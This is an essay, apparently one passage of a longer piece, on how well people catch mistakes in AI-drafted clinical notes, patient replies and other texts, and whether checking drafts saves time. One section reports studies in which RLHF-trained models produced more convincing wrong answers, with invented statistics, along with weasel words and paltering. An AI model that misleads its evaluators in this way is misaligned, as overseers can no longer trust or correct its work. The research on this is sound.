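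A language model found the errors. Its input was the patient's message, the draft, information from the chart and up to five earlier replies to similar messages. The model first decided whether the draft contained an error, then chose labels from a list of 59 types. When a physician independently labelled 100 of the drafts, their results agreed exactly on 50. The physician found at least one error in 57 drafts, and the model did in 36. Of the 134 labels the model assigned, 59 matched the physician's.

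The model was particularly likely to miss problems in clinical reasoning, which the physician found in 54 drafts and the model in 36. It also tended to miss breaches of a clinic's own procedures, some of which were unwritten. If clinicians miss the same errors as the model, the used drafts may have contained more mistakes than were counted, and the true gap would be narrower. The lower error rate in used drafts is still encouraging, but it doesn't show that clinicians catch 60% of errors.

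### How review improved dictated notes

Dictated hospital notes provide some of the best evidence that review can work. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% that *For the record* cites comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). The study covered 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two American health organisations in 2016.

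The software turned each dictation into text, a professional medical transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed the note. To establish what the physician had said, a student supervised by two doctors listened to the recording repeatedly, at different speeds, and transcribed it. Annotators compared each version of the note with this transcript. Two physicians then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or legal proceedings.

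| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors | Errors of any kind per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 7.4 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 0.4 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 0.3 |

The percentages measure how many notes had at least one significant error, so a note with six errors counts the same as a note with one. The improvement looks even larger when measured by the total number of such errors, which fell by more than 95%.

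The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 427, and the physicians reduced it by another 20. The physicians still made a real contribution, because they halved the errors that the transcriptionists had left, and those may have been the hardest to find. But a clinician who reviews an AI draft usually has no transcriptionist to check it first, so we shouldn't expect that clinician to achieve the full drop from 63.6% to 7.8%.

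In some hospitals, physicians correct the speech-recognition text themselves. A 2017 study by Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found 4.3 times as many errors in documents that emergency clinicians in Australia produced this way as in documents they typed. When a transcriptionist was involved, the signed notes had about 0.3 errors per 100 words, compared with 0.45 in typed notes that Zhou and colleagues had examined earlier. The two sets of notes may differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that thorough review can make machine text at least as accurate as ordinary typing.

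Physicians seem to have been much better at removing nonsense than at restoring missing words. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, nonsensical substitutions fell from 31 to 12 (61%), while deletions, where one or more words were missing, fell only from 174 to 133 (24%). Most of these errors were trivial, and the signed-note counts include any the physicians added.

In one case, a physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it when reviewing the text. The remaining sentence was grammatical and described a plausible prescription, but it now meant giving the opioid on a fixed schedule.

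Some errors got through even though they were clearly marked. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians may have forgotten what they had said, but more likely some of them signed without reading the line.

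### Does the result carry over to fluent text?

Readers can often spot speech recognition errors without hearing the recording. In the dictated notes, "driving a Camry" became "driving an Academy", and an instruction to follow up in a few days became "neck veins are evaluated". Other errors read as smoothly as correct text, such as "no distal biliary obstruction" where the physician had reported an obstruction. Language models tend to make this second kind of error.

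In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products for primary care, every product left something out at least once, but the evaluators saw no errors in names or numbers. *For the record* cites research on model-written notes in which 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and the models omitted relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Inventions were more often serious, as 44% of them could have changed a diagnosis or treatment, against 16.7% of omissions. That works out to about 0.65 serious inventions per 100 note sentences and 0.58 serious omissions per 100 transcript sentences. Since a conversation usually has more sentences than its note, serious omissions may well be more numerous.

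The same review cites a direct comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant and invented material. Still, finding an omission in a fluent note is a different task from removing garbled phrases, which physicians did well in dictated notes.

Clinicians may also have less to check a draft against than transcriptionists, who can play the recording and compare it with the text. AI scribe products differ in whether they keep the audio and transcript, and *For the record* prefers automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but a clinician who doubts a sentence can then consult only their memory, the chart and perhaps the patient.

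Machine translation offers a closer test, because its output is usually fluent and translators work with the original beside it. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as negated statements, changed numbers and corrupted acronyms. Other professional translators rated the texts before and after editing and found large improvements, often close to the maximum possible. An automatic quality score did not improve for the medical texts, which is another reason to be cautious about using a model to count errors.

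Professional editing can greatly improve fluent machine text, but it left some serious mistakes in place. Translators whose screens highlighted possible errors edited 16–20% more of the planted errors than translators without highlights, so those without highlights must have missed some.

Doctors reviewing fluent replies to patients did much worse in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians missed two thirds of the deliberately flawed drafts on average. They were professionals too, but a reply to a patient has no original text to check each line against, so the physician has to work out what the answer should contain from the message, the chart and general medical knowledge.

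Editors' success with dictated notes therefore probably carries over best when a trained editor can compare the text line by line with a complete source. It carries over less well when the draft selects, summarises or advises, which is what people mostly want from a language model. The difference can't be quantified because the tasks and people in these studies vary in too many ways.

### Visible errors and checkable errors

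A mistake that is easy to see in a draft can still be hard to check, and the reverse is also true. A blank in a dictated note is obvious, but only the recording or the physician's memory can fill it. The missing baking powder wasn't visible in the draft, but anyone could find the omission by looking at the screen. The hardest mistakes to catch are invisible in the draft and also require expertise or an unavailable source to check. Missing medical advice is an example, because a doctor can compare the draft with the patient's message word by word and still not notice that the reply lacks a warning it should include.

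The table lists the mistakes roughly from most to least visible. Those that leave no visible sign are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The order is a judgement based on cases from different studies with different editors.

| Type of mistake | Example | Visible in the draft? | What it takes to check | What editors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or nonsense | Question marks in place of a word | Yes, to anyone who reads the line | The recording, or the speaker's memory | Physicians cut remaining nonsense by 61%, but 16 signed notes kept blanks |
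| Repetition | Two clips describe the same action | Yes | Comparing neighbouring clips | Accounted for 83% of deletions from weaker drafts |
| Wrong person | Another patient's name in the greeting | Yes, to someone who knows who the patient is | A glance at the chart | Less common in drafts that clinicians used |
| Omission of something displayed in the source | Baking powder | No | Comparing the draft with the screen | 5 of 8 added it to the stronger draft, 1 of 6 to the weaker |
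| Plausible but wrong detail | A turn of 45 degrees instead of 90 | No | Replaying the scene and judging the angle | 1 of 13 corrected it |
| Technical detail | A circle around the wrong part of a neuron | No | Replaying the scene and knowing some anatomy | 2 of 15 revised it |
| Detail from a hidden source | Chili sauce | No | Information missing from the editing screen | One editor changed it to ketchup |
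| Omission of needed advice | No direction to more urgent care | No | Clinical judgement about what the reply should contain | Slightly more common in used drafts, on very few cases |

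## Why do people miss mistakes in a draft that is already written?

A physician dictated an opioid prescription with the words "as needed", then signed a note that left them out. At least five things other than ignorance could explain the oversight. The physician may have trusted the software and skimmed the note. The sentence was grammatical, which may have made it seem accurate. The physician may have treated the draft as a starting point and looked only for small improvements. Nothing marked the missing words, and checking for them would have meant going back to the recording.

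All five produce the same signed note. To tell them apart, an experiment has to change one thing and hold the rest constant:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to expect if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the machine | Whether people think a machine or a person wrote the text | They miss more when they think it was a machine |
| Fluent prose | How polished the text is, with the same mistakes in it | They miss more in the polished version |
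| Anchoring on content | Whether people start from a draft or an empty page | The final text stays close to the draft |
| Omission | Whether the mistake is a false statement or a gap | They miss the gap more often |
| No access to the source | Whether people can consult the source | They miss more without it |

Few studies manage such a clean comparison. Most change two of these things at once.

### Deference to the machine

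Vicente and Matute gave participants an easy task, which was to judge whether dark or light cells were more common in squares of 2,500 cells, presented as tissue samples. A fictitious AI labelled each sample positive or negative. Its labels were usually right, but always wrong for one type of sample with a 40/60 split. People working alone got those samples wrong only about 6% of the time.

In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who received the AI's advice made about three times as many errors on these samples as those who did not. The second experiment (199 people) tested whether people would keep making these errors after the AI was removed, and the third (197 people) tested whether doing the task alone first would protect them from the bad advice.

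| Experiment and group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

*Errors on the samples for which the AI's advice was always wrong.*

Doing the task alone first did not visibly protect people from the AI's mistakes. People who had just classified these samples almost perfectly did as badly with the AI as people who had used it from the start. The errors also continued after the AI's advice stopped. In the second experiment, participants later saw five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had worked with the AI put an average of 2.91 of the five in the category its mistakes had favoured, compared with 2.15 for the others.

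Many participants knew that the AI was unreliable. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used it reported noticing errors, as did about 81% of participants in the third. Participants there rejected the wrong advice nearly two thirds of the time on average, but the standard deviation was 0.41, close to the maximum possible for that average (0.48). So there were probably two groups, one that followed the bad advice almost every time and one that almost always ignored it.

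It is less clear that trust was the reason. In the first two experiments, people who made more errors also rated the AI as more accurate and helpful. But Vicente and Matute collected these ratings afterwards, when anyone who had missed the AI's mistakes would naturally think it accurate. The correlation disappeared in the third experiment. People also can't have been deferring to on-screen advice once the AI was off. Vicente and Matute suggest that they were slow to start looking carefully again, or had learned a false rule from the AI. The task was also classification, not writing. Participants could check a one-word label against a picture at a glance, whereas an editor has to check many claims, often against several sources.

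In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation. The study measured these attitudes a week before the task, so performance can't have caused them, though a generally careful temperament might explain both the attitudes and the performance.

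People who appear to trust a draft may partly be avoiding the work of correcting it. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply a correction for every error they flagged, participants accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

People can also become less deferential. In the experiment behind *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback over four trials. When they disagreed with a helpful assistant, they changed their minds to agree with it over 80% of the time in the first trial and 95% in the fourth. With an unhelpful assistant, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. But a doctor who overlooks a mistake in a reply may never hear about it, so may not get the feedback that made these participants more cautious.

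Unlike these experiments, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison in which only the label on a piece of writing changed. The researchers selected 45 published computer science papers and had GPT-4o write an alternative abstract for each from extracts of the paper. Then 297 people with a computer science background edited three abstracts each. Some received the published abstracts and others received the AI versions. The researchers told only half of the participants which kind they had. Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, and editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted their version.

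| Abstract | Average edit, origin hidden | Average edit, origin disclosed | Accepted, origin hidden | Accepted, origin disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 characters | 248 characters | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| AI-written | 245 characters | 211 characters | 70.6% | 77.3% |

Authors edited the AI abstracts slightly less after learning that AI had written them, which would suggest deference to machines, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Learning that a person had written the abstract reduced editing more (p = 0.045), so there is clearer evidence of deference to human experts.

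### Fluent prose that seems accurate

Even when participants weren't told whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, their edits to the AI abstracts were smaller by an estimated 63 characters. They also rated the AI abstracts more readable, at 73.0 out of 100 compared with 67.9 for the human ones. Their trust in AI and past use of it had little influence on how much they edited. This suggests that they edited less because of something in the text itself, probably its fluency.

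Authors could still guess the source when the label was hidden, and most of those who edited AI abstracts said they could often recognise AI writing. Those who said this changed 257 characters on average, compared with 158 for those who said they rarely or never could, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. If suspicion had any effect, it probably increased editing, so it can't explain why authors edited the AI abstracts less.

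The AI abstracts may have needed less work. Reviewers accepted them about as often as the human ones, even though they were edited less. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed the same abstracts with automatic measures of style and found that the AI versions started out with clearer sentences. But the human abstracts came from papers that leading conferences had already accepted, and authors who didn't know this still changed them by 310 characters on average, so the amount of editing depends on more than what a text needs.

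The evidence on readability is also mixed. Across human and AI abstracts together, authors edited less when they found the text more readable. Within the AI abstracts alone, readability did not predict the amount of editing after adjustment for confidence and background (p = 0.99). Unlike authors overall, those with doctorates edited AI abstracts more heavily than human ones, so experience may help people notice problems in text that reads well.

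The larger limitation is that Hazra and colleagues planted no mistakes in the abstracts. Their experiment suggests that people leave fluent text alone more often, but it can't show that they overlook errors in it, because that requires texts whose errors the researchers already know.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They used two tasks. In one, 35 evaluators read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

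Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval of the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a different rating model it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and approval of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

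The untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which exposed the mistake. The trained model's arguments were consistent and included more believable made-up evidence, such as statistics. Its faulty programs also became more convincing, even though they were harder to read than before. Evaluators had to rely on a few tests of their own, and the programs passed them.

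These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were tiny by current standards, and a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The rating model was not given the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible, and the model in training usually lacked the information to make a better one.

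Chandna and colleagues restored the passages for one version of the reading task, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained higher ratings at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators, so their critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces misleading text, but not on the finding that people approved such text when they saw it. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

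Later work gives that point some support. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test based on a marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points. The review also cites evidence that readers often prefer less human-like text, so warmth doesn't always win approval.

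An explanation can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

Participants judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was much more common with one type of explanation than in the other conditions, and least common with explanations that gave both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. An AI draft that gives reasons for its advice may therefore be harder to check than one that only gives the advice.

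Newer drafts are also more polished. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compares drafts from two newer systems with those generated by widely used hospital software. Across 51 patient messages, clinicians preferred the newer drafts mainly for their completeness and empathy. The gains in correctness were smaller, possibly because correctness had less room to improve. But if the tone of drafts improves faster than their accuracy, awkward phrasing will become a less useful warning sign of mistakes.

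### Anchoring on what the draft contains

In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston answered messages from fictional cancer patients, first from scratch and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), used 100 messages that GPT-4 had also written and an oncologist had checked for realism. The replies written from scratch averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160.

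Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. Compared with the oncologists' own replies, the drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things changed, but were less likely to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to state what the clinician would do next. The edited replies had much the same mix of content as the drafts (p = 0.81) and differed clearly from the replies written from scratch (p < 0.0001). The oncologists also agreed more about what to include when they edited drafts, with agreement rising from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

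Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. That would be anchoring, automation bias or both, but the study can't separate them. The oncologists may also have approved of the drafts. According to TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review*, 58% of the drafts needed no editing. If two doctors send the same draft unchanged, their replies will match each other and the draft, whatever their reasons. A busy doctor might also welcome extra explanation that a 34-word reply left no room for. It is harder to see why they would welcome fewer instructions for patients to come in, since they had often given such instructions themselves and could have added one in a sentence.

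Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In examples from one live trial covered by Hu and colleagues, physicians kept the pleasantries in the drafts but made substantive changes to the rest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed editing before clinicians sent them. Doctors may stick more firmly to their own judgement when the patient is real.

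If a draft's pull on its editor comes from the text and not the machine, human-written drafts should have the same effect. The abstracts experiment can test this because its editing screen recorded every keystroke. Da Silva and colleagues analysed 869 of these sessions, which averaged about 300 individual edits each. The AI abstracts started with clearer sentences, while the human ones connected their ideas better from sentence to sentence. Both differences remained after editing. Most bursts of editing changed only a phrase, and it is hard to improve the connections between the ideas in an argument that way.

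This is consistent with anchoring, but the authors may also have seen no need to rebuild an abstract that already seemed acceptable. A passage's initial quality predicted how much it would improve far better than whether a person or a model had written it. Weak passages improved most, and the best ones tended to get worse. Some of that is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when measured again.

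The label did change how some people edited. Among authors with at least a master's degree, those who knew their abstract was AI-generated restructured 16 percentage points less and replaced individual words and phrases 19 points more. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. Distrust of AI seems to have made these editors less willing to restructure the text.

Researchers can also study anchoring by varying time pressure. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), participants saw an AI's prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to give their own answer. In some trials the prediction was wrong, but participants knew enough to answer correctly. Each person worked under all four time limits with the same AI, so their trust in it should have stayed about the same. Beck and colleagues report that people anchored more strongly when they had less time. This may be because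 people start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it, but it could also be because they need time to check the answer.

### Omissions that leave nothing to notice

The oncologist study also suggests that people can miss what a draft leaves out. The oncologists judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged the urgency of the case or failed to convey it, so the dangerous error could be a missing sentence telling the patient to seek care at once. Oncologists who wrote from scratch often included such sentences, so they clearly had the knowledge, but reading the drafts seems to have done little to bring it to mind.

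To notice a gap, the reader has to work out independently what the text should contain, which is a large part of writing it. People working alone rarely missed the baking powder in the cooking video or the unannounced events in Skitka's flight simulation.

In all these cases, people could rely on a machine while looking for what was missing, so deference to the machine may explain part of the result. The dictated notes are a better comparison because the same physicians reviewed both kinds of error in the same documents. They corrected most of the remaining nonsense but only about a quarter of the deletions. But nonsense is unusually easy to spot, so a fairer test would use two versions of a draft, with the same fact wrong in one and missing from the other.

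### No access to the source

An editor can also miss a mistake because they have nothing to compare the draft with, or no time to compare it. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had the source passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 English words). At 250 words a minute, they could have read about a fifth of it in the three minutes allowed. In one version of the task, they chose the wrong one of two answers 43% of the time even before the model's extra training, and 58.5% of the time afterwards, which is worse than chance.

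Chandna and colleagues tested access more directly, though with a model as the judge. In one run, they kept their other improvements but cut the passages short again and hid them from the judge. Accuracy fell from 72% to little better than guessing. The model in training also lost most of the passage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from hiding it from the judge. But without the passage, the judge could not tell a true argument from a well-made false one, and more care or scepticism would not have helped. A clinician can have the same problem when checking a draft note after the scribe software has deleted the recording.

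## Is careful checking still faster than writing?

An editor who can consult the source still needs time to do it, and most organisations adopt drafting software to save time. A draft is faster than writing from scratch only if:

reading + checking + (chance of a repair × repair time) < writing time

Suppose a clinician takes 180 seconds to write a reply to a patient (all figures here are invented). Reading a model's draft takes 40 seconds, and checking it against the patient's record takes another 100. Four in ten drafts need a 60-second repair, which adds an average of 24 seconds per draft.

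| Way of working | Reading | Checking | Repairs | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | – | – | – | 180 s | – |
| Draft, with the check | 40 s | 100 s | 24 s | 164 s | 16 s |
| Draft, without the check | 40 s | 0 s | 24 s | 64 s | 116 s |

The unchecked draft saves 116 seconds, 100 of them from not opening the record. The real saving would be slightly larger, because a clinician who doesn't open the record will find fewer mistakes to fix.

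Clinicians also consult the record when they have no draft. If looking things up takes 100 of the 180 seconds, writing the reply takes 80, and with a draft they instead spend 64 seconds reading and repairing it.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the figures against company filings, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving the two wrong figures for somebody else to deal with.

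To compare time with errors, Lijo divides the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. In the invented example, suppose the check catches a mistake in one reply out of 20. Skipping it then saves 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, for each extra mistake. That is worthwhile only if a mistake takes less than 33 minutes to put right, which might be true of a wrong appointment time but not of a wrong dose.

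### Timing real replies to patients

Hospital software records when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues used these records in a 2023 trial at the University of California San Diego, reported in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024). They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive AI drafts immediately or after a three-week wait. Another 70 physicians, who had not volunteered, worked without drafts throughout. The three groups sent 10,679 replies.

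Access to drafts increased the time between opening a message and starting the reply by 21.8%. The time between starting and sending fell by 5.9%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The volunteers' medians had been about 26 and 70 seconds, so this amounts to roughly six seconds more reading and four seconds less writing. Replies also became 17.9% longer.

These figures include replies by physicians who ignored the drafts available to them, so they may understate the effect on those who used one. The drafts also came from 2023 models, and current drafts probably need fewer repairs. One draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the first sentence, about the patient's knee, and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury. Repairing a draft like that takes about as much work as writing the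 reply.

The Groningen study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues recorded which replies started from a draft. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies.

| Starting point | Before starting the reply | From starting to sending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, at least 10% word match with the sent reply | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, less than 10% match | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

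*Median times, which need not add up to the median total.*

Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent 14 seconds less on the reply than those who started from a blank page, but 19 seconds more before they began it. The difference in total time was four seconds and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). Because clinicians chose when to use a draft, the two groups of messages may have differed in difficulty.

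Short drafts looked more promising. Among the shortest quarter of the drafts that clinicians kept, the median total time was 117 seconds, and the replies were about as long as those written from scratch (35 words compared with 34). However, this group included only 53 replies, and they may have answered easier questions.

The logs do not separate reading from checking, but the time spent on each can be roughly estimated. The drafts that clinicians kept had a median of 53 words, which take about 13 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. That accounts for most of the extra 19 seconds and leaves little time to open the patient's record. Some clinicians may have checked the record before timing began or after starting the reply. The researchers also excluded the slowest 4% of times at each stage as likely interruptions, which may have removed some unusually thorough checks.

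Replies were slightly faster with AI drafts in the New York study. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a reduction of about 7%. The researchers took these times from existing logs, and the health professionals had chosen which drafts to use. If they mostly used drafts for simple messages, those replies would have been faster anyway.

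The professionals used a draft only about one time in five, so a saving of 24 seconds per use averages less than five seconds per reply. Spending six seconds on each draft they decided not to use would cancel that saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds about 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message. For a message that takes 20 seconds to read, that would be another 27 seconds. The researchers could not tell how often people read the drafts they didn't use.

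### What the Dartmouth study measured

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, and said that physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than they would writing their own. The study's conference paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, did not measure time, and no clinician edited a draft in the main experiments. The university lists measuring editing time as future work.

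The paper's researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data. They tested the models on two sets of 300 real messages and one set of 100 partly synthetic ones. For each message they had a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the model's draft. A small language model then matched the two texts sentence by sentence and estimated how much a clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it to arrive at the clinician's own reply. The score combines two shares:

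- *precision*: the share of the draft that the clinician could keep
- *recall*: the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained

The combined score (the harmonic mean of the two) runs from 0 to 1. On the 100 partly synthetic messages, the highest score was 0.26, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain. The researchers interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing.

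Translating that into time requires further assumptions. The score counts additions and deletions as equal work, but deleting a paragraph takes a moment, while adding a sentence means thinking of it and typing it. Gemini's drafts had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43, so the clinician would have to delete most of the draft, but over 40% of what they wanted to say was already there. The score also ignores the time needed to read and check the draft.

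The method also assumes that clinicians would edit a draft until it said what they would have written unaided. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24. Clinicians evidently answer the same message very differently, so a low score doesn't mean a draft is bad. A clinician given a colleague's sensible reply would probably send much of it unchanged, and the eye surgeons in the study by Sharma and colleagues left most of their AI drafts alone. The Dartmouth score is therefore a better estimate of the work needed to turn a draft into the clinician's own answer than of the work clinicians actually do.

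One of the university's examples shows why that work can be slow. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Typing that question takes seconds, but the physician first has to set aside the draft's explanation and think of a different one.

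Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says in the same article that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts become substantially useful once clinicians need to edit less than 30% of the content, and that editing 75% may take longer than writing the message themselves. His guess is plausible and comes from an experienced doctor, but the study did not test it.

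### The saving from drafts left alone

Sharma and colleagues timed surgeons in a controlled setting. The surgeons took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 27.9 seconds when they started from a draft they could edit. That is a saving of 46%, much larger than in the hospitals' logs.

But the minority of drafts the surgeons edited took 50.2 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The remaining drafts must have averaged about 21 seconds, so nearly all the saving came from drafts the surgeons didn't edit.

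The surgeons may still have been careful. The questions were general, so they had no patient record to consult, and an experienced surgeon can judge a familiar answer while reading it. In the formula's terms, checking took almost no extra time. The answers also scored higher for accuracy and completeness than those written from scratch. But a surgeon who overlooks or tolerates an error also takes about 21 seconds, and the one who left "one week" instead of correcting it to "two weeks" saved time by doing so.

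### Less effort and a better tone

A draft can be useful without saving time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in reading or reply times in the Stanford pilot, but clinicians reported a lower workload and less emotional exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across live pilots, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

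Tone may improve too. One San Diego physician liked the drafts' empathy and wrote that "it makes me feel better sending it", though others found the tone "overly nice". In Groningen, replies based on drafts had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for those written from scratch. Patients may welcome the extra explanation, but the study did not survey them.

Lower effort is a good reason for a clinician with dozens of messages to answer at the end of the day to want drafts. It is weaker evidence of oversight, because it can mean less typing or less thought. One eye surgeon said that when she wrote from scratch, she always wondered whether she was forgetting something. A draft may relieve that worry even if it only looks complete.

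### What better models can speed up

If the model in the invented example made no mistakes, the draft would need no repairs and would save 40 seconds instead of 16. Reading and checking would still take 140 of the original 180 seconds.

OpenAI's researchers applied a similar formula to longer tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared AI models with professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. Professionals reported needing 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster if nobody reviews its work. Graders preferred its work to the professional's in 39% of cases. If a professional reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the expected time is:

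4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That makes the work only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, an older model, the same procedure would have taken longer than working without AI. The calculation understates how much the models help, since many rejected attempts needed only small repairs. Lijo also calculates the best case, in which no attempt needs repair, and gets a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Newer models should come closer to that limit, but raising it much would require faster review.

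A person could also review less as models improve, but the three physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) were unwilling to. They reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were keeping to their treatment and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, but rated the time saved at 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant no difference from writing the report themselves. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the physicians having to check the whole report because they were responsible for all of it. The study is tiny and relied on ratings rather than measured time, but it illustrates how a draft that needs few edits can still take a lot of checking.

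Lijo's mathematical model gives the case for checking less. It assumes that the chance of still missing a mistake falls exponentially as checking continues. The best checking time is then:

checking time = κ × ln(*q* / *q₀*)

Here *q* is the share of drafts with a mistake, κ is the average time needed to find a mistake, and *q₀* is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. If a mistake takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but ten hours to deal with if the reviewer misses it, *q₀* is about 0.85%. The reviewer should then check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain a mistake, and for less than a minute if 1% do. In both cases about 0.85% of the final texts still contain a mistake, so a model that makes fewer mistakes saves time without making the final texts more accurate.

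However, the reviewer has to know the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, the reviewer would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind carefully and find no mistakes. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is wrong about the rate, using an AI reviewer that could look up each figure in a financial brief. In the test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. Based on the times given in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

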